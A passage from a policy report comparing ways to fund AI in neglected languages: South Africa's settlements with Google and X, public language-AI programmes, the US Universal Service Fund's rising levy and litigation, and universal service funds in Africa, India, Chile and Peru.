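| Google's advertising tools | Must support all South African languages | Must follow EU rules on transparency and on favouring Google's own services |
| Money from Google | R300 million to R500 million a year | R688 million (about $40 million) over five years, or R138 million a year |
| Levy on search, social media and AI companies | 5% to 10% if talks failed | None |
| Posts that link to news | Meta and X must restore their visibility | No such requirement |

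The remaining support for local languages is mostly training. Google's settlement sets aside R11.6 million over three years to train publishers, about 1.7% of the total, and only part of that is for local languages. Schutters reports in *Google makes good on MDPMI settlement terms with nationwide vernacular training* that the workshops teach publishers to use Google's tools in their own language. The article appeared in the Daily Maverick, which was also Google's partner in the training. Google's Marianne Erasmus writes in *Bringing AI and Digital Skills Closer to Home* that the team travelled more than 5,800 kilometres and taught in Afrikaans, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and English. The training may well be useful to small newspapers that rarely get any. But Google's advertising tools already supported two of the five languages, and teaching publishers in isiZulu does not enable them to sell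 advertising in that language.

The remedies for X and its sister company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, became weaker still. X had stayed out of the negotiations, so the commission imposed obligations on it. Both companies appealed, and they settled in November 2026. *X talks its way out of tougher CompCom remedies* (Mawson, 2026) reports that X's support for publishers shrank from three years to two and that xAI's obligations became a voluntary undertaking. X will record its workshops and translate them into up to five local languages, but only if there is enough demand. If a duty to serve included such a condition, it would exclude the smallest language groups.

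The commission had limited power over companies of this size. Daily Maverick's *Competition Commission report on Big Tech and media offers scant hope* quotes its report as saying that breaking up Google's advertising business in South Africa alone would probably fail because the market is so small. In August 2025, while South Africa was still negotiating its own trade terms, President Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries that regulated or taxed American technology companies. Markovitz, who belonged to a group that made submissions to the inquiry, thinks these threats and the South African treasury's constraints made the levy unworkable. Litigation was another risk, and a settlement gave publishers money immediately.

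The commission partly made up for its weakness by tying one requirement to decisions made abroad. If the EU or the United States orders Google to restructure its advertising business, Google must do the same in South Africa within six months. A small country can use such a clause for any reform that a larger one also wants. It would help much less with languages, since the EU and the United States have little reason to order support for isiZulu.

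The promises that survived are at least enforceable. In a second analysis, *Media and Digital Platforms Inquiry final report*, Markovitz explains that companies must submit a sworn statement each year that they have complied, and that the commission can take persistent offenders to a tribunal that can impose penalties. The proof of compliance is therefore the company's own word. That is probably good enough for workshops, which publishers either attended or did not, but it would be much weaker proof that a product works well in a language.

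### Services that governments pay for

A government that cannot or does not want to compel developers can pay for a service itself. Adams and colleagues counted 52 countries with government-led initiatives on culture and language in AI, and 47 with a policy framework. Many of these initiatives fund datasets, language tools or a national model. Taxpayers bear the cost, so governments don't have to divide it among developers, and foreign companies have nothing to appeal against.

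Singapore, which has one of the better-funded programmes, has committed 70 million Singapore dollars to models that handle Southeast Asian languages and cultures in several media, including speech and text. The programme builds on SEA-LION, a family of models that supports 13 languages of the region, including Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian. The programme's designers paid particular attention to people who switch between languages mid-conversation, a habit that official lists of supported languages don't capture.

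India's Bhashini programme had to start with languages that had no digital data. IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026) reports a December 2026 speech in which Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, described the method.

1. Fieldworkers showed people pictures and recorded them describing what they saw, which produced natural speech without requiring anyone to read.
2. The speakers also translated what they had said, so that the recordings could be used to train a first model.
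3. Bhashini built a practical service around that model, such as a telephone service or a job search in the local language.
4. People who found the service useful were more willing to contribute further recordings, which Bhashini used to improve the model.

State governments now run their own data collection campaigns, some paid and some unpaid. Goa's chief minister launched one for Konkani. Bhashini has more than 350 language models and over 100 uses for them, and other developers can build on its work. These figures don't show how accurate the models are or how many people rely on them. Nag's account suggests that useful services and data collection depend on each other, which is a problem for any law that only requires developers to gather data.

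In July 2026 South Korea promised a free, homegrown chatbot by the end of the year, to reduce reliance on foreign platforms and narrow the digital divide, according to CNA's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026). Korean already has plenty of digital text, so the plan would mainly help people who cannot afford a good commercial model. For them it would work much like requiring AI companies to offer free access, except that the state would provide it.

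The main risk of building a public model is that it falls behind. The European games showed how far open-weight models can trail commercial ones, and a government would have to keep spending to match them. Recordings and translations stay useful for longer, because every developer can use them to train the next model. But companies may ignore even free data for a language that earns them nothing, and none of these programmes requires them to use it.

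### Proposals for a levy or a duty

AI companies would have had to pay South Africa's abandoned levy, although the money was meant for news publishers and not for better AI. Google's objections, summarised in *Our response to the Provisional Report on the MDPM Inquiry*, would also partly apply to a levy for languages.

Google argued that the Competition Act gave the commission no power to threaten such a levy. A parliament could solve that by passing a law. Google also called the levy disproportionate because it would fall on all digital advertising revenue, most of which has nothing to do with news. This objection would be weaker against a levy on AI revenue that paid for AI in neglected languages, because the money would be raised from and spent on the same kind of product. Google's third objection was that taxes on digital services are trade barriers and probably break South Africa's trade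 obligations. This is harder to answer, because most of the companies that would pay are American, and the threat of tariffs worked even though the levy was only a suggestion.

A national levy would also raise the least money in the countries that need it most. If people and businesses in a poor country spent $20 million a year on AI, a levy of 5% to 10% would raise $1 million to $2 million. At the earlier illustrative cost of $2 million per language, that would pay for one language at most, and many poor countries have dozens. Several countries would have to pool their levies, or richer ones would have to contribute.

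Of the other proposals, *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* and Jacobin go furthest, proposing a right of access to AI and utility status for it. *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* focuses on training data. Schlaepfer would use government contracts, which need no new regulator but affect only companies that want to sell to the state.

Bhatia and colleagues make a more modest call for independent tests and published results. As law, this would be only a disclosure rule, but it would be a sensible place to start. It would cost much less than a duty to serve, and a regulator would need such tests to enforce a minimum standard in Santali or isiZulu.

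## The United States universal service fund

The United States has charged telecommunications companies a levy since the late 1990s, whereas South Africa dropped its proposed levy before collecting any money. The US Universal Service Fund now spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks and on discounts for poor households, schools, libraries and clinics. But the levy rate is at a record high, and companies have backed out of building many of the connections they promised.

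### From AT&T's prices to a separate fund

The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and required it to make telephone service available, as far as possible, to all Americans at reasonable charges. In the early decades, AT&T was a regulated monopoly. The FCC pursued its goal with a mixture of open and implicit subsidies, according to Judge Clement (2026) in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

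An implicit subsidy is a cross-subsidy within a company's prices, and it works only while the customers who overpay cannot switch to a cheaper rival. Suppose a telephone line costs $20 a month to provide in a city and $60 in the countryside, and there are seven city customers for every rural one. A monopoly can charge everyone $25 and cover its costs. If a rival then offers city customers a line for $22, they will leave, and the old monopoly must either charge rural customers $60 or lose money on them.

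When Congress deregulated the industry in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, it replaced the implicit subsidies with open payments. Section 254, which the act added to the older law, requires every carrier that provides telecommunications between states to contribute on an "equitable and nondiscriminatory basis". Because its competitors pay too, no carrier can avoid the cost by choosing only customers who are cheap to serve. Section 254 also sets the principle that rural and low-income customers should have access to services at prices reasonably comparable to those in cities.

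Congress defined universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" and told the FCC to update it as technology changed, instead of fixing a list of services for the fund to support. The FCC has used this freedom to move much of the money from telephone lines to broadband, but it still bases companies' contributions on their voice revenue.

### Where the money goes

The fund has four programmes. The table uses spending figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund and Related FCC Broadband Programs* (2026).

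| Programme | What it pays for | 2022 | 2024 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Cost | Networks in places that are expensive to serve | $4.25 billion | $4.51 billion | 52% |
| E-Rate | Discounts for schools and libraries | $2.08 billion | $2.61 billion | 30% |
| Lifeline | Discounts for low-income households | $0.61 billion | $0.94 billion | 11% |
| Rural Health Care | Discounts for rural hospitals and clinics | $0.50 billion | $0.53 billion | 6% |
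| Total | | $7.44 billion | $8.59 billion | |

More than half of the fund's money goes to companies based on where their customers live, regardless of what those customers earn. Lifeline is the only programme that gives discounts to individual households because they are poor, usually $9.25 off a monthly bill. A poor urban household that does not receive Lifeline helps pay, through its phone bill, for subsidies that can benefit a wealthy household in a remote valley.

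### How the FCC sets the charge

The FCC recalculates the charge every quarter with the help of USAC, the non-profit company that runs the fund.

1. Each carrier forecasts the revenue it will collect from customers for interstate and international telecommunications. Calls within a state do not count. About 3,400 companies are large enough to have to file a forecast.
2. USAC adds up the forecasts. It also estimates what the four programmes and their administration will cost.
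3. The FCC divides the cost by the revenue, after two adjustments. It first subtracts the cost from the revenue, because carriers pass the charge on to their customers and then report those surcharges as revenue. It then takes off 1% for bills that nobody will pay. The result is the contribution factor, which is the rate of the levy.
4. The rate takes effect unless the FCC intervenes within 14 days.
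5. USAC bills the carriers each month and pays the money out. Carriers may recover the charge from customers but may not add a markup.

The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) shows the calculation. The fund needed $2.003 billion, and the carriers expected $7.222 billion in revenue.

Factor = 2.003 / (0.99 × (7.222 − 2.003)) = 0.388, or 38.8%

A customer with $10 of interstate service on a bill could therefore pay up to $3.88 on top.

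### Why the rate keeps rising

The rate has risen sharply in recent years. It rose from 18.8% to 24.4% in mid-2019 (Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, 2019). USAC's *Contribution Factors* lists 32.6% for the first quarter of 2023 and 37.6% for the first quarter of 2026. *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4* (Neenan, 2026) reports a record 42% for the last quarter of 2026.

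Payments grew by 15% between 2022 and 2024, which explains part of the earlier increase, but over the past year the cause has been falling revenue. The next table combines the FCC's *Proposed Fourth Quarter 2025 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025) with USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026). The amount needed in the last quarter of 2026 is an estimate calculated from the 42% rate.

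| Quarter | Revenue charged | Amount needed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $7.870 billion | $2.153 billion | 38.1% |
| October to December 2026 | $6.910 billion | about $2.03 billion | 42.0% |
| Change | −12% | −6% | +3.9 points |

The fund needed less money than a year earlier but had to charge a higher rate because revenue had fallen. If revenue had stayed at $7.870 billion, a rate of about 35% would have been enough.

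The rate also climbs faster as revenue gets smaller. With costs fixed at $2 billion a quarter, the FCC's formula gives these rates:

| Revenue charged | Rate | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | 33.7% | |
| $7 billion | 40.4% | 6.7 points |
| $6 billion | 50.5% | 10.1 points |
| $5 billion | 67.3% | 16.8 points |

A higher surcharge gives customers another reason to switch to services that the levy does not cover, which would reduce the revenue further.

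One-off savings have hidden some of the problem. For the third quarter of 2026, the FCC used $125 million of unspent E-Rate money to reduce the amount it had to collect. Without that money, the rate would have reached about 42% one quarter sooner than it did.

The next increase is larger. Neenan (2026), in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*, reports a third record in a row. If the fund's costs had stayed at $2.03 billion, revenue would have had to fall 9% in one quarter to produce this increase, about twice as fast as in the quarter before, so the increase probably reflects higher costs as well as falling revenue.

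Some rules that the FCC wrote when rates were much lower no longer work as intended at rates this high. One rule exempts the international revenue of companies that earn less than 12% of their revenue from interstate service, to keep any company from owing more than its entire interstate revenue. A company with $2 million of interstate revenue and $8 million of international revenue gets no exemption, because its interstate share is 20%. At the rate for the third quarter of 2026, it would owe about $2.8 million, more than its entire interstate revenue. The FCC acknowledges that this can happen and invites such companies to ask for a waiver.

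INCOMPAS (2022), a trade association, warned in a February 2022 letter of a 40% rate within four years. The rate passed 40% only a few months after that period ended. INCOMPAS asked the FCC to charge broadband revenue as well, which it said would bring the rate below 4%. At today's costs, a 4% rate would need about $53 billion of revenue a quarter, nearly eight times the present amount.

Such a change would save some households money and cost others more. A household that spends $10 a month on interstate calls and $60 on broadband now pays a surcharge of up to $4.20, and would pay $2.80 under a 4% charge on both services. For a household that spends $2 on interstate calls and the same $60 on broadband, the surcharge would rise from $0.84 to $2.48. Some of those paying more would be low-income broadband users, whom the fund is supposed to help, although the amounts are small.

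### The court cases

Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, has been trying to stop the levy in court since the FCC set the rate for the first quarter of 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the group argued that the levy violated two constitutional limits on delegating government power, because Congress had given the FCC too much discretion in raising money and the FCC had then passed this power to a private company, USAC. The Fifth Circuit agreed.

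The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in June 2025. It found that Congress had "sufficiently guided and constrained" the FCC's discretion (Lide and Stokes, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*). The ruling settled the main constitutional question. Congress can let a regulator set a levy's rate if the law defines clearly enough what the money is for and who pays.

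Consumers' Research then won a different case. On 15 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the FCC had broken a statute, the Government Corporation Control Act, when it set up USAC in 1997. An agency needs specific permission from Congress to create a corporation that acts on its behalf, and the FCC had none. The FCC argued that Congress had accepted USAC by using it to run two temporary programmes during the pandemic, but the judges did not consider that enough. They cancelled the 38.1% rate for the last quarter of 2025 because the FCC had relied on USAC's figures to set it.

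The ruling directly affects only that quarter. Lide and Stokes, who are telecommunications lawyers, see no reason the same argument would fail against later rates, and Consumers' Research has challenged every rate since the Supreme Court's decision. Carriers must keep paying in the meantime. The FCC can ask the full Fifth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, or it can appeal to the Supreme Court. Neenan reports that consumer groups also plan to contest the ruling.

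The Supreme Court upheld the levy itself, and Congress could probably fix the problem in the second case with a short law authorising USAC. The challengers would not have had this argument if Congress had named an administrator in 1996. Countries that create a levy fund can avoid the problem by naming the fund's administrator in the law.

### Attempts at reform

Congress has discussed changes to the fund for years. In June 2025, Senators Deb Fischer and Ben Ray Luján revived a working group of members from both parties and both chambers, which asked for ideas that autumn. In October 2026 the group was still only nearing a discussion draft, according to *USF Working Group ‘Getting Closer and Closer’ to Discussion Draft* (Neenan, 2026).

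The Congressional Research Service lists several ways to pay for the fund. Lawmakers could extend the charge to more kinds of companies or services. They could instead use the proceeds of spectrum auctions, in which the government sells the right to use radio frequencies, but these raise money only when there are frequencies to sell. Or they could pay from the federal budget, which would spread the cost over all taxpayers and end the surcharge. The fund would then depend on Congress to approve the money, but companies that build rural networks need support they can rely on for a decade or more.

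Some Republicans want to cut back or redesign the programmes before looking for more revenue. Hearn (2026), in *Prominent Republicans Continue to Question USF's Future without Reforms*, reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a former chair of the House committee responsible for telecommunications, holds this view. The worry is reasonable. A broad new base would make it easy to raise spending, because a rate of 4% attracts much less attention than one of 48%.

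The FCC has meanwhile concentrated on administration. In August 2026 it asked for comments on USAC's costs, audits, speed and board (*Maximizing Efficiencies in Universal Service Administration*, 2026). Industry groups and consultants had complained of slow decisions and of audits that differ between programmes. Some wanted board members with financial expertise instead of nominees of the interest groups that the fund affects. Better administration might reduce waste, but it cannot lower the rate much. Running the fund cost $66 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 3% of programme spending. If it had cost nothing, the rate would have been 37.1% instead of 38.8%.

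### How much the subsidies buy

Spending figures overstate how many people a discount connects. Lifeline spent $943 million in 2024, enough to give about 8.5 million subscribers a discount of $9.25 a month for the whole year. But some recipients would have paid for phone service without the discount. If one in ten would otherwise have gone without service, each additional subscriber costs $1,110 a year, compared with the yearly discount of $111. If half would have gone without, the cost is $222.

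Recipients who would have paid full price still gain $111 a year, which matters to a poor household. That is a reason to value Lifeline as income support, but it does not add subscribers. To find out whether a discount widens access, a regulator therefore has to estimate how many recipients would have bought the service without it, because a count of recipients includes these people.

High Cost support raises a similar question about companies, which might have built or kept some of the networks without a subsidy. The amounts per home are much larger. One recent scheme, Enhanced A-CAM, offers carriers about $18.3 billion over 15 years to provide broadband of at least 100 megabits per second to roughly 2.7 million locations. That is about $450 a year for each location. Carriers must newly deploy broadband of that speed at only around 700,000 of them. At the other two million, the money goes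 towards improving or maintaining it.

Groups disagree about whether the fund should keep paying for networks that already exist. NTCA, an association of rural broadband companies, wants High Cost support to shift from construction to operation and maintenance. If a remote network can never earn enough to cover its running costs, its argument is reasonable, because ending the subsidy could close a network that the public has already paid to build. But NTCA's members would receive the money, and a subsidy for running costs has no natural end. Other groups asked the FCC to change nothing until it had assessed what a newer federal construction programme achieves.

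Temporary support also tends to be extended. In November 2026 the FCC planned to vote on extending an alternative cost model of the Connect America Fund, the broadband part of High Cost, for another two years. The model would otherwise have ended in December, according to Law360's *FCC To Vote On Extending Rural Broadband Support Fund*.

### The 2020 rural broadband auction

The FCC created the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund to spend High Cost money more efficiently. It let companies bid in a reverse auction instead of calculating what each one needed. It planned to commit up to $20.4 billion in two phases.

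The first-phase results were announced on 7 December 2020. Nearly 200 bidders won $9.2 billion over ten years to connect 5.2 million homes and businesses, or about $177 a year for each location. Enhanced A-CAM pays well over twice as much. The two schemes serve different places, so they are not directly comparable, but the low price was the main attraction of an auction.

By January 2025, many of the winning bidders had defaulted on awards worth $3.3 billion, and 1.9 million locations would no longer get service through the programme. Both figures are more than a third of the total.

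The Congressional Research Service suggests that the auction itself was partly to blame, because it rewarded cheap proposals over more expensive ones that were more likely to be completed. For example, two companies might bid to connect a village. One has built in similar terrain and asks for $2,500 per home. The other has not, underestimates the cost and asks for $1,500. The second company wins because of its mistake, and when it discovers the real cost it may prefer to default. Some companies blamed their defaults on a rise in construction costs, especially during the pandemic. Both explanations may be true, since a company that bid very low has little room to absorb higher costs.

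The abandoned awards averaged about $1,740 per location and the remaining ones about $1,790, so the defaulters had not asked for unusually little overall. They may still have asked for too little to cover building costs in the places they bid on. Testing this would require comparing bids with those costs area by area.

The order of the steps made the defaults more harmful. The FCC had already eliminated the other applicants while it was still reviewing the winners' detailed applications after the auction, so when a winner defaulted, no runner-up could take over.

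If a company defaulted before 6 June 2025, the area it abandoned can receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, a $42.45 billion construction scheme that Congress created in 2021. The programme has moved more slowly than planned, and federal officials were still reviewing the states' proposals in January 2026. If the company defaulted later, the area is not eligible, and its residents would have to wait for something like the auction's second phase, worth up to $11.2 billion, which the FCC had not started by January 2026. Some of them could be worse off than if no company had ever bid to serve them.

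### Funding base, targeting and proof of delivery

The funding problem was avoidable. A levy is more likely to last if the review that updates the list of supported services also updates the list of services subject to the levy. A levy on AI revenue could have the same problem if the law named one product, such as chatbot subscriptions, and customers moved to another.

Choosing the lowest bid does not direct money to the people with the worst service. Before the 2020 auction, the FCC recognised that tribal lands had struggled to attract broadband, but it gave tribal organisations no priority in applying or bidding. A priority was feasible, because the FCC gave tribes an early opportunity that same year to obtain radio frequencies over their own lands. If a regulator wants an auction to reach a particular group, it has to reserve money for that group or give extra weight to bids to serve it.

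The fund checks what companies pay in more systematically than what they deliver. Carriers forecast their own revenue each quarter, and USAC later compares the forecasts with their annual reports. A carrier that forecast too little pays on the difference at the average of the year's two highest rates, while one that forecast too much gets a refund at the average of the two lowest. On the 2026 rates those averages would be 40.4% and 37.3%, so an error in either direction costs the carrier money. Carriers also write the annual reports themselves, but the rule removes the gain from skewing a forecast.

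A 2020 law requires the FCC to map broadband service location by location and to let the public challenge the map. Public challenges help because residents know whether a company offers service at their address. Enhanced A-CAM requires carriers to reach half of their promised locations by the end of 2026, three-quarters by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. These deadlines should reveal failures before most of the 15 years of support has been paid out.

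Oversight of the administrator has been weaker. When the FCC made USAC the permanent administrator in 1998, it said that a review of the company's performance would be useful, but it has never carried out a formal one. In the 2020 auction, if the FCC had kept the runners-up available until it finished checking the winners, it would have had other bidders to turn to when winners withdrew.

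## Universal service funds in Africa, Asia and Latin America

Most speakers of neglected languages live in Africa, Asia and Latin America, so regulators there would probably run any fund that paid for AI in those languages. Many of these regulators already run universal service funds for telephones and broadband. Chile brought payphones to about 5,900 rural communities at a low cost to the state, while other countries have collected a levy for years and left much of the money unspent.

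### How the funds are set up

At least 51 of Africa's 54 countries have a universal service fund or are creating one, according to *Universal service funds in Africa* (Okeleke, 2023). Okeleke works for GSMA, the mobile operators' association, which surveyed regulators, ministries and companies in 40 countries.

Telecom operators usually pay these funds a fixed share of their yearly revenue, from 0.2% in South Africa to 3.5% in Chad. Some revenue, such as handset sales, can be excluded. Botswana, Kenya and Tanzania also charge other businesses, such as broadcasters and couriers, often at a lower rate.

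A fixed rate brings in money whether or not the regulator has plans for it, so the balance grows when the regulator spends slowly. The American rate, by contrast, changes with the fund's costs.

The telecommunications regulator manages the fund in 70% of the countries that have one. A separate agency does so in 18%, and in the rest a ministry runs the fund or several bodies share the work. In Cameroon, for example, the regulator collects the levy, the central bank holds it and a ministry authorises the payments.

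### Money collected and not spent

A GSMA survey from about 2013 found that 64 funds worldwide held more than $11 billion unspent, according to *GSMA urges regulators to review USF approach*. More than a third of the funds had paid out nothing, the Kenyan newspaper The Standard reported.

The Alliance for Affordable Internet (A4AI), which campaigns for cheaper access, studied African funds for the World Wide Web Foundation's *Universal Service and Access Funds* (2018). It found $177 million unspent in the 13 countries that published figures and estimated that $408 million was unspent across all 37 countries with a fund. It also found that the funds paid out 54% of what they collected in 2016.

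Okeleke's survey is more recent but covers fewer balances. Twelve African authorities held $265 million, more than half of what their countries had collected over the previous five years. Across the continent, operators paid in at least $1.5 billion between 2018 and 2022. Mbugua, also of GSMA, still uses that total in a later article, so current balances may be quite different.

| Date | Funds | Unspent |
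|---|---|---|
| About 2013 | 64 worldwide | More than $11 billion |
| About 2013 | India alone (part of the total above) | About $4 billion |
| 2018 | 13 African countries with published figures | $177 million |
| 2018 | All 37 African countries with a fund | $408 million (estimate) |
| 2023 | 12 African authorities that answered GSMA | $265 million |

GSMA's members pay these levies and would gain if governments cut them. GSMA's earlier study, *Sub-Saharan Africa*, proposed that governments consider closing inactive funds and returning the money to operators. The African balances are still fairly credible, since the authorities themselves supplied the $265 million figure. A4AI, which wanted governments to spend at least half of the money on getting women online, also found that funds paid out only about half of what they collected.

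GSMA's conclusions need more caution. Its chief regulatory officer, Tom Phillips, said of the 2013 survey that the money collected "far exceeds the amount that is needed to ensure universal access". But by Okeleke's estimate, bringing mobile broadband to nearly everyone in just six African countries would take $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion more than companies would invest on their own. That is more than the five-year total reported for the whole continent. (Phillips was speaking about funds worldwide, and a decade earlier.)

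A fund with a low balance may still work poorly. A4AI estimated that five African countries, including Kenya and Uganda, had left at least $59 million unused or diverted it to agencies outside the sector. Ten authorities told GSMA that they had spent everything they collected, but fewer than half of them regularly publish performance reports.

### India's failed first auctions

India's fund (now Digital Bharat Nidhi) had gone largely unspent for years when political pressure led the government to try reverse auctions in 2002, according to Wu's *Maximum Impact for Minimum Subsidy* (2010). The telecommunications department set a maximum subsidy for each region, and the lowest bid won.

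The first auction, in March 2003, was for public telephones in 520,000 villages. In 19 of the 20 regions the only bidder was BSNL, the state-owned telephone company, and it asked for the maximum. The second auction, to replace old village telephones, had the same result.

The Technology Policy Institute blames the rules for the failure. The department had based the maximum mainly on figures from BSNL, whose accounts combined different services, so officials could not work out what a village telephone cost. BSNL also benefited from high cost figures in another way. Callers paid a surcharge to support unprofitable lines, nearly all of the money went to BSNL, and the size of the surcharge depended on the same cost data. Other companies could normally bid only if they already provided rural service in the area, which few did. Wu adds that the established company failed to build what it had promised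 in the early rounds.

Later auctions let in more companies and technologies, and the subsidies fell.

| Auction | Competition | Reduction from the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003, village telephones | One bidder in 19 of 20 regions | None |
| September 2004, second telephone in larger villages | Two bidders in 115 of 300 areas | 17% |
| November 2004, villages with no telephone | Rival bids in 3 of 12 areas | 15–20% |
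| March 2005, household lines | Private companies won about a quarter of areas | 60–75% |
| 2007, mobile masts | BSNL won 80% of the money | 30% |
| 2007, mobile service using the masts | Zero bids in 38 of 81 regions | 100% in those regions |

This is good evidence that auction rules matter, because the country and the fund stayed the same. It isn't conclusive, since the auctions covered different services and the mobile market was growing quickly. The zero bids make rural service look more profitable than it was, because the fund had already paid for much of the network.

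Because bids were low, India's government seemed likely to award barely a quarter of the roughly $920 million it had set aside for the 2007 mobile service auction. But it kept charging operators 5% of their revenue. The low bids and continued charges help to explain why the universal service fund held about $4 billion a few years later. Earlier failures to award contracts well also added to the balance.

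An AI fund could easily repeat India's early mistake. If only one company has good speech data in a language, that company will probably be both the main source of cost estimates and the only serious bidder.

### Chile's payphone auctions

Chile created its fund in 1994 and paid for it from the national budget, not from a levy. The fund awarded subsidies as follows.

1. Municipalities, neighbourhood groups and companies asked Subtel, the government's telecommunications office, for payphones in particular places.
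2. Subtel grouped the requests into projects, usually of 20 to 50 nearby places, and forecast ten years of costs and revenue for each project.
3. A project qualified if it would lose money for a company but benefit society overall. Subtel set the maximum subsidy equal to the expected loss.
4. Subtel published the area to be served, the quality required, the deadlines and the highest price for calls. The lowest bid won.
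5. The winner installed the phones and Subtel inspected them. The Treasury normally paid only after Subtel had certified the work, a rule that the Digital Regulation Platform's *Chile’s Telecommunications Development Fund* (2020) recommends to other countries.

In Chile, the average subsidy was $3,600 per payphone, down from the $10,000 to $20,000 the government had paid before. Dipres' *Programa de Evaluación de Proyectos Gubernamentales 1998* (1998), an evaluation for the country's budget office, gives the results of the first three years.

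| Year | Subsidy available | Subsidy awarded | Communities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.73 billion pesos | 0.84 billion pesos (48%) | 726 |
| 1996 | 3.56 billion pesos | 0.37 billion pesos (10%) | 1,632 |
| 1997 | 4.85 billion pesos | 3.40 billion pesos (70%) | 2,146 |

Chile awarded less than half of the available money in these years, but companies agreed to serve 4,504 communities, many of them without a subsidy. A survey that measured only unspent funds could have counted Chile's fund as a failure.

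Companies in Chile were slow to install the phones they had promised, and only 224 were working by the end of May 1998. But Subtel's *Memoria 2001* reports 5,899 phones in service at the end of 2001, or 97% of the 6,059 promised. Wellenius's *Closing the gap in access to rural communication* (2002) reports that the share of Chileans living in places without basic telephone access fell from 15% to 1%. Mobile networks were spreading at the same time and probably contributed.

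The subsidy depended heavily on competition. The dominant local company bid zero where it faced strong rivals and asked for the maximum subsidy where it had none. Average winning bids rose from 40% of the maximum in 1995–96 to nearly 100% by 2000. Mergers may have caused this rise, but Subtel may also have auctioned the easiest places first or become better at estimating costs.

The subsidy was also only part of what the service cost. Rural operators could charge other companies unusually high fees for connecting calls to their phones, and the largest earned 60% of its revenue from these fees. Callers elsewhere probably paid for some of the rural service through their phone bills.

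Four remote regions in the far north and south received 22% of the subsidies but accounted for only 1.8% of the people covered. Poor urban areas were also eligible, but by 1998 the fund had not awarded them any phones, partly because of how it assessed projects.

Companies had to keep the phones running for at least ten years. In 2001 Subtel and several universities inspected 1,520 of the phones, about a quarter, and Subtel brought 50 charges against companies for late or poor service. That year it also dropped a planned auction for 663 more communities, after finding that mobile or other phone service had already reached, or was close to reaching, several of them.

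Later oversight was weaker. *Informe Final de Evaluación Programa Fondo de Desarrollo de las Telecomunicaciones* (Gaymer, Gaete and Santoro, 2010) found no structured inspection programme and no measurement of how much people used what the fund had paid for. At the end of 2025, the fund still had no formal method for evaluating finished projects (Dipres, *Informe de cumplimientos de compromisos al 31-12-2025*). It was still awarding subsidies by public tender in June 2026 (Subtel, *Informe Nacional Estado de Avance*, 2026).

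### How Peru's payphones lost their users

Peru copied Chile's method but paid for it with a 1% levy on telecommunications revenue. It set aside $150 million for auctions held between 1999 and 2001, and the bids reduced the cost to $50 million. The winners also received valuable radio frequencies, so the true subsidy was higher. Some winners did not build everything they promised, possibly because they underestimated the cost. Still, the fund brought satellite payphones to about 6,500 villages, mostly between 2001 and 2004.

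Peru tied more of the money to lasting service than Chile did. It paid part of the subsidy when it awarded the contract and part when the company had installed the equipment. It paid the rest in half-yearly instalments over several years if the company met performance standards, according to the World Bank's *Telecom subsidies*.

Even so, people had largely stopped using the phones by 2011. OSIPTEL's *Evaluacion de resultados de los proyectos rurales de FITEL* (2011), a study for Peru's regulator that included a survey of 360 communities, found average use of 22 minutes a day on one company's phones and 15 on another's, compared with a forecast of 102. Nearly a quarter of the people who looked after the phones reported faults. About half had no phone cards to sell, often because restocking meant a trip to the city.

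The main reason was competition from mobile phones, which 93% of people preferred. Demand had never reached the forecast, and the payphones began to lose money once mobile networks arrived. The licences ran for 20 years, but the contracts had no provision for adjusting to such a change. The study suggested paying operators for a minimum number of minutes in selected places, which would keep some payphones running but would also subsidise a service that most people no longer wanted.

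A long contract to run a specialized model for one language would carry the same risk, since general-purpose models could catch up within a year or two. An AI fund could reduce that risk with shorter contracts.

African funds face a related problem. Okeleke estimates that nearly 200 million Africans had no mobile broadband coverage in 2022, while more than 800 million had coverage but did not subscribe. Many in the second group could not afford a device, lacked digital skills or found no useful services. Building more masts will not help them, and subsidised devices may not reach the people they are meant for. In Rwanda, some handsets that the government subsidised for rural areas ended up in cities.

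### What the more successful funds did differently

Wellenius credits Chile's results to competition, simple procedures and effective political leadership. In Africa, by contrast, authorities in 15 of the 34 countries that answered GSMA's question mainly hand out money by directive, while those in 12 mainly use competitive bidding. Directives give politicians more room to choose projects for their own reasons, although the survey does not show whether funds that use them perform worse.

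Copying Chile's auctions would probably not be enough, because an auction needs officials who can estimate costs, write a contract and check the work. *Bridging the digital divide in Africa via universal service funds* (2023), an academic study based on 25 interviews, concludes that weak institutions limit the funds' effectiveness. Okeleke also reports political interference, high staff turnover and a shortage of legal and technical skills.

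Monitoring of the funds' results is often weak. In countries where both groups answered, 78% of fund authorities told GSMA that they had a system for monitoring results, but only 11% of companies agreed. The companies have a motive to complain, but fewer than ten African countries regularly publish performance reports, which supports their view.

A fund also needs a way to deal with auction winners that fail. In 2009 a company won Chile's largest auction, for internet service in about 1,500 rural areas, by asking for no subsidy, but its financing then collapsed. The government gave the licence to the runner-up, which began service in September 2010. The American auction of 2020 had no such fallback.

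Some countries have looked for ways to stop money piling up in their funds. Ethiopia has drafted a rule that would reduce the levy if its fund failed to spend or commit more than 75% of its income over two years. This would protect companies from paying into a fund that doesn't use the money, but they would also benefit if the fund was badly run, while the people waiting for service would get nothing.

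Morocco lets operators either pay 2% of their revenue or carry out an approved project themselves. If the project costs less than the 2%, they pay the difference. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could improve its own service in a neglected language instead of paying into a fund. The developer would have an incentive to propose languages it already planned to improve, so the regulator would have to check that the project went beyond those plans.

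## Coverage obligations in mobile phone licences

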